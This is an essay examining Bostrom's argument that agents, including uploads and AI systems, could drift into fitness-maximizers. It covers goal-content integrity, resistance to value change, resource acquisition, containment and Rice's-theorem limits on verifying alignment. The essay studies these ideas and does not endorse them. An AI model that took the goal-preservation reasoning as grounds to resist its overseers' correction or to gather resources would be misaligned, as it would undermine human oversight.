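# Whether growth, enhancement and learning can turn agents into fitness-maximizers they were not made to be

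## Bostrom's argument that error-free copying is not enough

Natural selection works on any population whose members reproduce, pass on their traits, and differ in ways that affect how many successors they leave. The types that multiply fastest come to make up most of the population, whether or not anyone wants them to. In living things, the differences come from errors in copying genes and from the mixing of genes in sex. A future population of digital minds might reproduce without either. In *The Future of Human Evolution*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2004) gave reasons to doubt that this would keep the population's character as its founders made it. Even an agent copied without error may change during its life into something that nobody intended and that it showed no sign of at the start.

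The remark takes up a few sentences of an essay that argues more broadly against what Bostrom calls the Panglossian view, the belief that evolution will continue in good directions because it has so far produced minds, language and rising prosperity. He replies that past progress may have been luck, and that even a reliable trend can end. He argues for agnosticism rather than predicting that things will go badly, and supports this with two scenarios in which evolution keeps producing complex and intelligent things while everything people care about disappears. Fitness here means how fast a type of agent multiplies or gains resources relative to others in a given environment. It covers copying software and spreading forms of organization as well as having children.

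### Uploads and the two bad outcomes

Both scenarios start from uploads, minds that run as software. In *Whole Brain Emulation*, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) describe scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. No one has made a human upload. According to Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, no method has yet recorded the activity of a whole brain, neuron by neuron and spike by spike, in any organism. In *A connectomics milestone*, Januszewski and Jain (2026) announced the largest wiring map so far in September 2026. It maps a male fruit fly, with just over 166,000 neurons, and they write that modelling the 86 billion neurons of a human brain remains out of reach.

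Uploads matter to the argument because they could reproduce quickly. They need no pregnancy or childhood, so their population could double in days or less, faster than any economy grows. Bostrom notes that artificial intelligences could multiply as quickly. Unless something limited the copying, average income would fall until further copying became unaffordable, and who could still afford it would depend on small differences in efficiency.

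In the Mindless Outsourcers scenario, uploads learn to split their mental faculties into modules and trade them. An upload hires an arithmetic module to do its accounts, then a language module to put its thoughts into words, then an executive module to run its personal affairs. Uploads that prefer to do their own thinking are like people who knit their own cardigans; they are less efficient, and over time they lose out. The result may be a society with structures far more intricate than any human mind, but with nobody conscious in it. The loss would be the absence of consciousness rather than the replacement of biological humans, since Bostrom holds that conscious machines would matter just as much.

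In Bostrom's milder scenario, All-Work-And-No-Fun, consciousness survives, but things people do for their own sake, such as humor, love, games, art, friendship and sport, become rare or vanish because agents who skip them get more done. The fittest way of life might be constant, drab work to improve the eighth decimal place of some measure of output.

Bostrom supports the idea that love and games would stop improving fitness by pointing out that human tastes are already out of step with it. A man who wanted as many offspring as possible would donate all he could to sperm banks, but hardly anyone does. Our dispositions formed under past conditions, so they are weak evidence of which dispositions would win under new ones. He also considers a more hopeful idea, that play and art might survive as costly signals, which are displays that only a capable agent can sustain, like the peacock's tail.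 He finds this idea hard to rule out but weak. Much display in nature serves the choice of mates, and uploads need not mate. Auditors could inspect an agent directly and certify its qualities using fewer resources than any display would. A costly signal also need not be worth having. Kwakiutl chiefs, for example, competed by publicly destroying their wealth.

### Eudaemonic agents and fitness-maximizers

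Bostrom calls agents "eudaemonic" if they retain consciousness and such "hobbyist" interests. Non-eudaemonic agents lack one or both, and they include the unconscious bundle of modules in the first scenario and the conscious drudge in the second.

"Non-eudaemonic" and "fitness-maximizing" describe different properties, although the two go together in Bostrom's scenarios and his phrasing sometimes invites readers to equate them. A fitness-maximizer is an agent whose dispositions, whatever its motives, make it spread as much as it can. Many agents without consciousness or hobbies do not do this. Bostrom calls many non-eudaemonic agents harmless and many highly useful, as other species are to us. His example is non-sentient robots that own property, which might hold a growing share of the world's wealth and still leave eudaemonic agents richer, if they increased total wealth. Only non-eudaemonic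 agents that shrink the niches open to eudaemonic agents are an evolutionary hazard.

Fitness is relative to an environment, so an agent that loves music and conversation could also be the fittest type in a society whose laws and customs reward such a life. Bostrom's remedy depends on this possibility.

The distinction affects what would count as evidence for the developmental claim. An upload that lost all its interests and sat idle would no longer be eudaemonic, but it would threaten no one. Bostrom fears an agent that loses, or learns to override, what it valued for its own sake and also comes to behave in ways that help it spread. In this report, a "conversion" is that change within the life of one agent. Bostrom calls it "crossover", a term he also applies to eudaemonic agents who have non-eudaemonic offspring.

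Bostrom also distinguishes two ways eudaemonic agents might lose the competition. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive without shrinking in number while their share of the population and its wealth falls towards zero. He counts the second outcome as a disaster too, because the fitness-maximizers would have used up space, sunlight and matter that could have served better purposes.

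### From perfect copies to changed agents

If evolution leads by default to one of the bad outcomes, Bostrom sees only two ways to avoid it: stop the dangerous variants from arising, or change the conditions so that eudaemonic traits are the fit ones. The seventh section of his essay examines the first.

Bostrom concedes that an advanced society could probably reduce mutation, in the narrow sense of copying error, to a negligible level. Error-correcting codes repair faults in transmission. Uploads could compare each copy with the original several times before running it. Designers of tiny self-copying machines could encrypt the control system so that almost any random change destroys the machine. Even biological parents could screen embryos for unwanted mutations, and could avoid the reshuffling of genes by cloning. The arithmetic supports this. If one check misses a fault once in a million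 copies, three independent checks all miss it once in a million million million. But the checks must be independent, since a flaw shared by all three would let the same fault through each of them.

Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, reach the same view from engineering. By the definition they use, a population evolves by natural selection only if its members multiply and pass on their traits inexactly. Without inexact copying, selection has no new variation to act on. They propose halting construction whenever a checksum, a number computed from the machine's instructions, fails to match. But they also report ways that heritable changes could arise without errors in the instructions. A robot arm with a construction fault, for example, might build arms with the same fault. They list the ability to learn from the environment among the things that make a replicator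 evolvable, and hold that replicators become less safe as they gather information from more diverse sources.

Bostrom's main step is of this kind. Faithful copying controls one source of new character, and he names four others.

- Mental modules from different minds, once combined, may produce effects that none of them produced alone. The Outsourcers, who share and swap modules as a matter of business, would run this risk constantly.
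- An agent may enhance its intellect or its emotions, or install a capacity it never had. The new parts act in combination with the old, and the result may not be fully predictable.
- Ordinary growth and maturation could bring out a fitness-maximizing, non-eudaemonic character "even where none is manifest at conception".
- New memetic influences, that is, ideas and practices that spread from mind to mind, might trigger such tendencies in an agent that would otherwise never have shown them.

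A piece of notation from Sandberg and Bostrom makes the logic plain. They describe a system by its state *x* at each moment and by a rule *f* that carries the state forward under the inputs *I* that the system receives:

*x*(*t* + 1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*))

A perfect copy has the same starting state *x*(0) and the same rule *f* as its original, but it receives different inputs *I* because it works elsewhere, meets other people and hears other ideas. Checking the copy before it runs establishes that *x*(0) is right, but not what *x*(*t*) will be at any later time. Memetic influence is part of *I*, and maturation is the effect of *f* over a long period. Enhancement and the swapping of modules change *f* itself, after which the original is no longer a good guide to how the copy will develop.

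The same notation also limits the claim. Sandberg and Bostrom expect emulations to drift apart through noise or chaos, yet to stay within the range of what the original would have done under the same noise. If that is right, an unmodified upload can become through experience only what the scanned person could have become through the same experience. The range may still be wide, since an upload might have experiences that would not fit in a human life. But whether unmodified minds can be converted into fitness-maximizers depends largely on how far people can change, and there is evidence about that.

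Bostrom's sentence about maturation describes a character that is not *manifest* at conception, which covers two cases. The character may already be present but hidden, as a disease of middle age can be in an infant's genes, or it may be absent and arise only from what the agent later encounters. These cases call for different precautions, because a better examination at the outset might find a hidden disposition, but no examination of the agent alone will find one that depends on future events.

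### Three claims in one passage

Bostrom draws his conclusion in a single sentence: it is doubtful that even an advanced form of life could "predict and avoid" the emergent effects of growth, enhancement and learning, in individuals or in communities that interact. He adds that preventing fitness-maximizing variants from occasionally arising may be infeasible, or may require a completely static society that bans personal experimentation and enhancement and permits no social reorganization. Such a "fossilized world", he thinks, would be undesirable in itself. The passage contains three claims, which can be true or false separately:

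1. *Possibility.* Growth, enhancement or learning can turn an agent that was eudaemonic at the start into a fitness-maximizer.
2. *Prediction.* Nobody can reliably tell from an agent's initial configuration (everything fixed when it is created, such as a genome, a brain scan or a program) whether it will turn.
3. *Prevention.* No society can stop every such change without becoming static.

Even if what agents want can change, a society may still be able to predict or prevent the change. Puberty alters what people want, and parents expect it years ahead. A society might also notice a change it had not foreseen and undo it. Bostrom mentions one way to do this in a footnote, the safety pact, in which an agent authorizes others to reverse its self-modifications. Conversely, a society might foresee a change but lack the power or the right to stop it.

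Of the three claims, the one about prevention is the most open to objection. A society could do more than check its copies without forbidding all change. It might permit some enhancements, delay others, or try them first on a few volunteers. Bostrom gives no argument that every such policy must fail. Even the static society might not be enough, because a ban on enhancement and reorganization would not stop agents from maturing and learning from everyday experience. The word "occasionally" helps his case, though, because it means a society would have to prevent every conversion, which is much harder than keeping conversions rare. Whether the standard should be zero conversions depends on how quickly a rare convert's descendants would multiply.

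All of this is conjecture, as Bostrom signals with "could", "might" and "may". He describes no mechanism by which an agent that loves art would stop loving it and start to multiply, gives no case in which this has happened, and doesn't estimate how often it would. The section has two references, to a book on nanotechnology for the encrypted replicators and to *Brave New World* for the static society, and neither bears on whether agents convert. At the end of the essay, he calls it a preliminary study meant to stimulate more rigorous work. The passage succeeds as an objection to the view that perfect copying guarantees a fixed character, because the objection requires only that conversion hasn't been ruled out, but Bostrom gives no reason to think conversion is likely.

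### What prevention can still do, and the proposed remedy

Bostrom has another argument against relying on prevention, which does not depend on development changing anyone's values. He says we can surely assume that some people alive today would upload if they could, make many copies of themselves, and gladly give up leisure or outsource their faculties if it increased their fitness. Their copies would multiply and in time dominate, even if everyone else's values were preserved perfectly, and he sees no practical and ethical way to remove such people from the population.

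He offers no evidence for this, but it is easy to believe that a few such people exist among billions. If they do, prevention fails in an open human population even if conversion never happens. The developmental claim therefore matters most where somebody can choose the founders, as when a colony admits only uploads of tested character or a maker designs its agents from scratch. Whoever chooses the founders can keep out existing enthusiasts, so the main question is whether the chosen agents will stay as they are.

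Bostrom concludes that prevention is a "non-starter" as the whole solution and can at most supplement other measures. He would use it where it takes fairly few resources, is ethically acceptable, and addresses a clear and specific harm that people can foresee. His example is a law against building powerful artificial intelligences whose goals are hostile to human values.

Bostrom relies mainly on the other solution, which is to change which traits are fit. A society might tax outsourcing and subsidize eudaemonic minds, so that outsourcing continues where it brings the greatest returns and the eudaemonic type still thrives. He doubts that a free market would achieve this on its own. Powerful non-eudaemonic agents might rob the others or manipulate the laws. The eudaemonic population might also lose its values as members cross over to the non-eudaemonic type without an equal number crossing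 the other way. Finally, the survival of eudaemonic life is a public good, which each person would like to see but leaves others to pay for.

Bostrom argues that no single country could keep up such a policy for long. A power that taxed its most productive agents would fall behind powers that did not, and selection would reappear among the powers themselves. He concludes that only a singleton could control evolution. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and to control major features of its domain, including taxation. It might be a democratic world republic, a dictatorship, a superintelligent machine, or even a moral code that its followers enforce on one another. The main danger, he says, is that if a singleton goes bad, a whole civilization goes bad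 with it. When one state among many goes bad, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or serve as a model for reform.

In the earlier essay, Bostrom says a singleton could allow novelty and experiment, rather than freeze society, because it could step in later if some development turned malignant. This amounts to letting conversions happen and dealing with them afterwards, which requires someone to notice them in time and the singleton's own agents to stay loyal. For colonists sent across cosmic distances, he suggests building in a fundamental desire to obey the singleton's basic laws and a duty to verify that all progeny share that desire. The standards would tighten as technology improves, until the chance of defection approaches zero. He regards this as basically a technical problem. But verifying progeny only checks copies, and he has already argued that faithful copies can change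 as they grow and learn. The enforcers might therefore convert too, unless engineers could make a desire to obey the law last through millions of years of growth, enhancement and learning. If engineers could do that, they could presumably make a love of music last as well.

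## How an agent's values could change, and why it might resist

An agent that loves music could stop playing it for several reasons, and only in some of these cases would it have become a fitness-maximizer. Suppose an upload that used to play the cello every evening now spends every hour earning money to run more copies of itself. It may be working so that it can have more music later. It may still want to play but be afraid to stop working, because uploads that stop cannot pay for their hardware. Or it may no longer care about music. Philosophers call what an agent wants for its own sake, rather than as a means to something else, a final value. The upload's final values have changed only in the third case, although its behaviour is the same in all three.

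If the competition ended, an upload that had put off playing music would take up the cello as planned. One that had suppressed its interest in music would also play again, though it could not have planned to. One whose values had changed would keep working and copying itself.

### Deferral and suppression

An agent that puts off acting on its values can be at very little competitive disadvantage. In a known argument about space colonization, two neighbouring civilizations set out at the same time. One wants to fill the stars with happy lives, and the other wants only to spread. Both send self-copying probes, which must already carry an artificial intelligence, star charts and a library of engineering, so an instruction to create good lives later might add one part in a billion to what each probe stores. If the extra load slowed the probe by one part in a trillion, then after ten billion light-years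 it would trail its rival by a hundredth of a light-year, which light covers in under four days. Chance differences in the spacing of stars would matter far more. The lag also could not grow without limit, because the expansion of the universe puts distant galaxies out of reach. The civilization that wants happy lives can therefore spread almost as fast as its rival and start creating those lives once there is nothing left to compete for.

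Its probes would behave like fitness-maximizers for billions of years without becoming them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) argues that such behaviour should be expected in general, because resources help with almost any final goal. Even a superintelligence that cared only about one small region of space would have reason to gather resources from the rest of the cosmos, since it could use them to defend the region and to work out how best to use it. Competing hard for resources is therefore poor evidence that an agent's values have changed.

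The colonization argument has two weak points. It assumes that the probes will keep their instruction, and still be disposed to follow it, through billions of years of doing something else, but whether agents are that stable is what's in dispute. It also assumes that the competition will end. An upload in a crowded labour market gives up an hour's pay for each hour it spends on music, and that will be just as true tomorrow. If the competition never ends, an upload that defers its interests until then will never act on them.

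Such an upload is in much the same position as some agents Bostrom mentioned in 2004, who survive competition with more efficient rivals only by constantly suppressing their eudaemonic inclinations. Others survive by losing those inclinations. Neither kind of agent plays the cello, but a tax on nonstop work and a subsidy for leisure could quickly bring back a suppressed interest, whereas an agent that had lost the interest would treat the tax as one more cost to minimize. Suppression therefore converts only an agent's conduct, which better conditions can undo, while an agent that has come to want only what helps it spread has converted fully.

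### Why fitness is a narrow target

An organism inherits mechanisms that helped its ancestors' genes spread in the environments of the time. It applies those mechanisms to whatever it meets now, whether or not they still help its genes spread. Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argue in *The Past Explains the Present* that we confuse a process with its products if we expect organisms to aim at spreading because natural selection favours designs that spread.

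Tooby and Cosmides give the example of incest avoidance. People appear to lose sexual interest in those they lived closely with in early childhood. Among our ancestors these companions were usually relatives, so the mechanism discouraged incest. Israeli kibbutzim raised unrelated children together in small groups from a very early age, and the children grew up without sexual interest in one another, although they would have been suitable partners. Tooby and Cosmides can explain this as the old mechanism operating in a new kind of nursery, whereas a theorist who took people for fitness-maximizers would have to look for a hidden advantage in it.

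New surroundings can also pull behaviour much further from reproduction. Symons (1990), in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation*, draws on fieldwork among the Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest who had recently been introduced to tobacco and cannabis. About half of the men and a third of the women smoked. Some walked four and a half hours to a village, worked there for two hours and walked back, for a supply that lasted twelve hours. Men who smoked tended to own less, and men who owned less tended to have more trouble obtaining wives. Symons does not find this puzzling, because no theory of evolution implies that a response to a new drug should be adaptive.

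These cases suggest an objection to Bostrom. An agent that spreads as much as it can must notice opportunities, weigh drawbacks, and change its methods when circumstances change. This takes complex functional design, which, according to Tooby and Cosmides, only natural selection and intelligent manufacture are known to create. Growth, new ideas and ill-matched mental modules would change an agent's wants whether or not the changes helped it spread. Far more possible wants are useless for spreading than useful for it, so most of the changed agents would be idle, obsessive or addicted. Value drift, meaning a change in an agent's final values that its earlier self did not intend, might therefore be common but rarely produce fitness-maximizers.

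A large change during life can increase fitness, but evolved examples give Bostrom's argument little support. The cleaner fish *Labroides* typically begins life as a female and becomes male when it is the largest fish in its group. Tooby and Cosmides say the adaptation is the rule for when to change sex, which each fish carries from the start. Following the rule increases fitness because selection shaped it over many generations of fish that met the same condition. An upload in a situation none of its ancestors had faced would have no such rule to follow.

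### Competition as a teacher

The objection holds for undirected change, but competition can give change a direction, for example when an upload tries different ways of living, keeps the profitable ones, and imitates its richer neighbours. An upload may also edit itself to compete, which would be the intelligent manufacture that Tooby and Cosmides allow for.

An evolutionary psychologist could answer that agents learn to pursue whatever they find rewarding, which need not increase their fitness. The Efe smokers, for example, had learned very well how to obtain cannabis. So an agent learns from competition to spread only if the rewards that shape it track its ability to spread. Most human rewards do not track fitness closely. In Bostrom's upload economy, however, they could, because income pays for copies. An upload that learned to love earning money, and spent it on copies, would have learned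 to spread without ever thinking about fitness.

Selection would then magnify these rare cases, and it would have more to work with among uploads because copies inherit acquired traits. Tooby and Cosmides point out that selection cannot build on an individual's passing characteristics, because they disappear when it dies. What an Efe man learns about tobacco, for example, does not enter his genes. But an upload copied in middle age passes on everything its life has done to it. If experience has made it slightly more single-minded, each copy starts from there, and the copies that become even more single-minded leave the most successors. A full conversion could therefore happen in small steps rather than one improbable leap.

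Drift could also produce a fitness-maximizer more easily than the objection assumes, because an agent can maximize fitness without wanting fitness itself. Bostrom argued in 2012 that a capable agent with almost any open-ended goal, such as calculating digits of pi, would have reason to acquire as many resources as it could. But the same reasoning applies to an agent that wants as much music as possible, which limits how much this reply helps Bostrom. If intelligence makes agents with different goals compete equally hard, an agent whose goals have drifted has no great advantage over one whose goals have not.

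The narrow-target objection therefore makes it less likely that maturation or a stray idea will turn an isolated agent into a fitness-maximizer. But it gives little reason to rule this out in a population of agents that learn from success and make copies of their changed selves.

### Why an agent would protect its goals

Agents might prevent the change. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that advanced AI systems would tend to preserve their goals unless something counteracted the tendency. He imagines an agent that loves books, and an arsonist who wants to alter it so that it enjoys burning them. By the agent's current values, this would be a disaster, because its later self would destroy the books it loves. It therefore has reason to resist, even if it would be content afterwards.

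Bostrom calls this aim goal-content integrity. He credits Omohundro with the underlying idea but avoids the word "drive", which suggests a felt urge. Most people fill out tax returns without any urge to do so, because it serves other things they want. He thinks that for software this aim is in a sense more basic than survival, because a program that can copy itself doesn't need any particular copy to survive, as long as some later agent pursues the same goals.

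The reasoning fits in one line. Let *U* measure how good a future is by the agent's present values. Let *π*(*U*) be the plan it will follow if it keeps those values, and *π*(*V*) the plan it will follow if it adopts some other values *V*. If the agent plans well, *π*(*U*) is the plan with the highest expected *U*, so

E[*U* | *π*(*U*)] ≥ E[*U* | *π*(*V*)]

for every *V*. Judged by the values it has now, the agent never gains by replacing them.

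The inequality assumes that an agent's values affect the world only through the plans it follows. Bostrom lists four situations in which an agent may deliberately change its final goals, and this assumption fails in each.

- Others may be able to see the agent's goals and respond to them. An agent that comes to value keeping its word for its own sake, and lets others verify this, can make deals that it would otherwise lose.
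- Others may simply prefer that the agent have certain goals, which gives it reason to please or to frustrate them.
- The agent may have a final goal about its own goals, such as becoming the kind of person whom compassion moves.
- Storing or processing part of a goal may cost more than that part is worth, if it will almost never affect a decision.

Two of these exceptions could lead a eudaemonic agent to choose conversion. If employers could inspect minds, they might hire only uploads that want nothing but work. An uploaded cellist with a child to support could then have good reason, by its present values, to become one. The need to save storage could also lead an upload to discard an interest it has long suppressed. If the cellist expects never to play again, its love of music takes up memory without affecting any decision, so discarding it may seem harmless. An upload that has only deferred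 its music has less reason to discard the interest, because it expects to need it.

Humans do not fit the theory well. Bostrom observes that we often seem happy to let our final values drift, perhaps because we do not know precisely what they are. Someone who decides to have a child may expect to value the child for its own sake, even if they do not care much for children when they decide. He suggests that such a person may already want to become someone who cares in this way, or may want a parent's life and accept the change that comes with it. An upload would inherit this willingness to let its values change.

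### Goals that are not a separate part

An agent that wants to keep its values may still lose them. Bostrom himself warns that an upload's goals could easily become corrupted during uploading, or in later operation and enhancement. In the one-line argument, *U* is a separate item that the rest of the mind consults, so an agent could improve its memory and reasoning without changing *U*. But nobody has found such a separate item in a human brain, and what a person loves seems to depend on memory, habit, attention and concepts, all of which change with learning.

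Kiefer (2025) argues in *On the possibility of deep alignment* that living agents differ from digital ones because their control structures and current states shape each other, so no level of control is in principle immune to change. People alter their habits, and even innate fear responses can change lastingly under the right circumstances. Someone who reads a book to learn about quantum physics may find that it also shifts their understanding of much else. An agent can thus end up with values it never chose, even if it had good reasons for each step.

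Kiefer thinks a conventional digital agent is more rigid, because it would have to use its current reward function, the rule that scores its outcomes, to decide whether to rewrite that function. This is close to Omohundro's argument, though Kiefer counts the rigidity as a defect. This rigidity would not protect an upload's values. In Sandberg and Bostrom's notation, the fixed part of an upload is the rule *f* that updates its simulated neurons. Its love of music would lie in the state *x*, in the connection strengths that learning constantly alters.

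Learning can also lead an agent to adopt a better model of the world that lacks the things its goal refers to, a problem Peter de Blanc described in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). Suppose a machine's goal is to keep as much caloric as possible in a tank. Caloric is the fluid that chemists once took heat to be. The machine then learns that there is no such fluid, only the motion of molecules. It might now aim at a high temperature or at a large amount of thermal energy. As long as the tank held one kilogram of water, the two rose and fell together. But if the machine must now choose between one kilogram at 80 °C and four kilograms at 30 °C, the smaller tank is hotter, while the larger holds more energy (120 kilocalories against 80, counted from freezing point). The old goal does not settle which tank is better.

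De Blanc looks for a procedure that translates a goal from the old model into the new, for instance by matching states that behave alike. An agent that wanted to preserve its goals would try this, and might often succeed. But if several translations fit the past equally well, something other than the original goal must determine which one the agent adopts. For example, an upload that values friendship between persons might come to live among minds that merge, split and rent out their modules. It could decide that friendship had always meant shared history, or frequent exchange between modules. If frequent exchange were also profitable, competition would favour agents that had chosen that translation, and each could sincerely believe its values had not changed.

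### Changes that an agent cannot judge beforehand

To resist a change, an agent must also foresee it. The philosopher L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) examines choices for which this is hard. Some experiences teach a person what something is like in a way no description could, and some of these also change what the person cares about most. In Paul's imaginary case, a person is offered the chance to become a vampire. Everyone who has accepted is delighted and recommends it, but they now judge by a vampire's preferences. The person deciding cannot know what the new life is like, and so cannot assign it a value in the ordinary way. Paul thinks having a first child is similar.

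In the inequality above, the agent compares futures by its present *U*. Paul's cases raise the possibility that it cannot work out how some of them rank under *U*. An upload about to install a new sense or emotion may have this problem. Satisfied users' testimony would not solve it, because users whose values had been changed by the installation would be satisfied even if the change ranked poorly under their earlier values.

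An agent can know a lot about how people in a different life behave without knowing what that life is like. If ninety of the last hundred uploads to install a module stopped playing music and began copying themselves, the next one can refuse without knowing how it felt. Paul's problem is most serious for the pioneers, who have no predecessors to observe. It also matters for agents that value discovery. Paul suggests that one can reasonably choose a transformative experience to find out who one will become, and an upload that took this attitude would not resist.

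Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes someone who does foresee the change. A young Russian nobleman will inherit vast estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a legal document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He asks her to promise never to consent, even if he later begs her to. He tells her that his ideals are essential to him. If he loses them, she should think of him as having ceased to exist, and regard the man who asks for her consent as someone else.

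Parfit uses the case to discuss personal identity and promising. If the middle-aged husband asks, his wife may feel that he cannot release her from her promise, because she made it to the young man. The case also shows that someone can prepare for a change in their values without trying to prevent it. The nobleman arranges that if he stops being a socialist, his later self will lack the power to act on his new values. To do this, he needs to know only the likely direction of the change, not its cause or date.

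The nobleman's arrangement depends on his wife. She must keep her ideals after he has lost his, and a guardian who learns and ages can change too. She must also be able to tell whether his values have been corrupted or improved, since he might have learned something true about the peasants or the land as he grew older. The guardians in Bostrom's safety pact must meet the same two conditions. The pact goes further than the nobleman's deed because it would restore the earlier values.

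The nobleman's deed works by leaving his later self poor, and a convert without resources will not spread far. This works less well when agents compete. Suppose a thousand uploads expect their values to change and only some of them sign such deeds. Converts who had signed would have little to copy themselves with, and would soon be outnumbered by copies of the converts who had kept their resources. Voluntary binding would therefore limit only the harm done by agents conscientious enough to bind themselves.

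### Persistence and the drive for control

Every agent that can die may also have something of the fitness-maximizer in it from the start. In *The Contingencies of Physical Embodiment Allow for Open-Endedness and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) begin from two conditions. The agent is part of the world it acts on, so the world can damage it. It must also spend energy to avoid drifting towards terminal states, such as death, that it cannot leave. They argue that such an agent needs a drive to keep itself intact, and that it can best do so by gaining control over what may happen to it.

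Their measure of control is empowerment, which depends on how much an agent's actions *A* reveal about the states *S* that follow:

*I*(*S*; *A*) = *H*(*S*) − *H*(*S* | *A*)

Here *H*(*S*) is the uncertainty about the next state, and *H*(*S* | *A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the action is known. An agent that can choose among four actions, each leading reliably to a different state, has two bits of empowerment. A dead agent has none, because it cannot affect which state comes next. Christov-Moore and colleagues use Nietzsche's term "will-to-power" for the pursuit of such control, and hold that every agent that maintains itself must have it to some degree.

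Seeking control falls short of maximizing fitness, because an agent could do it without making copies of itself, and might avoid making copies that would become rivals. Christov-Moore and colleagues also think the need to persist can lead agents to care for others, because agents that pool resources may all gain control, and a mortal agent can extend its concerns beyond its own death by helping others to live. They acknowledge that one agent may instead gain control by forcing another to serve it, and expect the outcome to depend heavily on the environment and the other agents in it. They present these ideas as a research programme, with simulations still to come.

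Kiefer, who co-wrote that paper, gives a different account of what underlies agency in his own paper. He argues that life's basic tendency is towards entropy, which he understands as variety and open possibility, and that a creature's drive to preserve its particular form constrains this tendency. He likens devotion to one's own structure above everything else to cancer. He thinks living agents can loosen such drives, and finds support for this in Buddhist, Stoic and Kantian ideals of selflessness. He thinks digital agents lack motivation of their own, and doubts that they will spontaneously become successful schemers.

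The two positions overlap, since Kiefer treats empowerment as one form of entropy maximization under constraints. Neither paper reports an experiment that would decide between them. If Christov-Moore and colleagues are right, a mortal agent already has a drive for control, which growth and learning would only have to strengthen. If Kiefer is right, an agent could give up such a drive, but the same openness to change would also allow it to acquire one. His view is less reassuring about populations than about individuals, because agents that let go of their own form leave fewer copies than agents that hold on to it. Selection could therefore make self-preservation universal even if it is not essential to agency.

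The dispute matters for uploads because their mortality would depend on how society treated them. Backups in several places would protect an upload from most accidents, but if it had to pay for its own hardware, bankruptcy could end it permanently. The reasoning of Christov-Moore and colleagues therefore predicts that uploads would seek more control if they had to earn their running costs than if somebody guaranteed those costs.

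## What can be predicted from the initial configuration

Suppose the founders of a colony have the upload of a single cellist and plan to run a million copies of it. They know its whole initial configuration, which consists of every connection strength in the simulated brain and the rule that updates them. They want to predict whether any copy will become a fitness-maximizer during fifty years of earning its running costs. They may still be unable to, even though they know more about the cellist than any parent or employer has ever known about anyone. Some of the reasons for this are much stronger than others.

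### What Rice's theorem rules out

The broadest reason comes from computability theory, the study of which questions a fixed procedure can answer. In 1936 Alan Turing showed that no program can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually halt or run forever. If such a checker existed, someone could write a program that runs the checker on its own text and then does the opposite of the checker's prediction, so the checker would be wrong about that program.

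Henry Gordon Rice generalized the result in 1953. His theorem covers properties that depend only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs, not properties of its text, such as its length. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no procedure can correctly decide for every program whether it has the property.

The proof turns any such procedure into a halting checker. Take a property that a program with no output at all would lack, and let *q* be a program that has it. To find out whether program *T* halts on input *i*, write a new program that first runs *T* on *i*, throws away the result, and then behaves like *q*. If *T* halts, the new program does everything *q* does and has the property. If *T* runs forever, the new program never gets as far as *q*, gives no output, and lacks the property. Deciding whether the new program has the property would therefore decide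 whether *T* halts. (If a program with no output has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property.)

The founders' question, whether an agent will ever become a fitness-maximizer, fits this pattern. An upload might play the cello and, in its spare time, run *T* on *i* one step at a time, having resolved to give up music and copy itself as fast as it can if the calculation ever finishes. This upload becomes a fitness-maximizer if and only if *T* halts, so no procedure can answer the founders' question for every possible agent.

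Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, used a construction of this kind to argue that nobody can compute whether a superintelligent machine will do harm. Their program runs an arbitrary calculation and harms humans if the calculation finishes. The argument assumes that a superintelligent machine could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input.

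Within weeks, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge published an objection, *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021). CSER points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary programs, whereas engineers study particular ones. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. Engineers could also build an AI that does not run arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people choose what to calculate for reasons, and hardly anyone would let an arbitrary calculation decide whether they keep loving music. The objection seems right, though CSER notes that a program that is predictable in principle may still be too complicated to predict in practice.

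One of Alfonseca and colleagues' own examples supports the reply. A busy beaver is a simple machine that writes the most symbols before halting of any with the same number of internal states. No general procedure can identify busy beavers, but particular cases can be settled. In a 2016 draft, they reported that the best five-state machine then known ran for 47,176,870 steps, and that about forty other machines remained unresolved. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge settled the remaining cases and proved that the known machine was the best.

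A limit on the agent's lifetime also removes the undecidability. To find out whether a copy will convert within a given number of steps on a given input, the founders can run it for that many steps. To cover every possible input, they can repeat the run for each one. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, note that a system which always halts and takes an input of *L* bits has 2^*L* cases to check. The question is then decidable, but checking every case is impractical. An input of 300 bits, less than forty letters of text, gives about 2 × 10^90 cases.

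Present AI systems are in a similar position. Agarwal (2026) points out in *No Certificate for Alignment* that language models with fixed context windows and finite numerical precision strictly fall outside Rice's theorem. They face NP-hardness instead. Roughly, any known method that can check a guarantee for every such network becomes impractically slow as the networks get larger.

The founders could also use a checker that certifies some agents, never certifies a bad one, and leaves the rest undecided. Rice's theorem permits this, but the founders would turn away some harmless agents. Melo and colleagues suggest making certification easier by building systems only from parts and operations that provably preserve the desired property. This helps a maker who designs agents from scratch, but does little for uploads, because a scan copies whatever the person's brain contained. The method also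 needs a function that classifies each output as acceptable or not. Such a function might detect an upload that had begun to multiply, but could not distinguish an upload that had lost its love of music from one that was only postponing music.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) models self-modification as a rule Φ that turns each program into its next version. If Φ makes at least one safe program unsafe, then under some further conditions no procedure can decide, for every program, whether the next version will have the same safety status as the present one. This result applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status under Φ.

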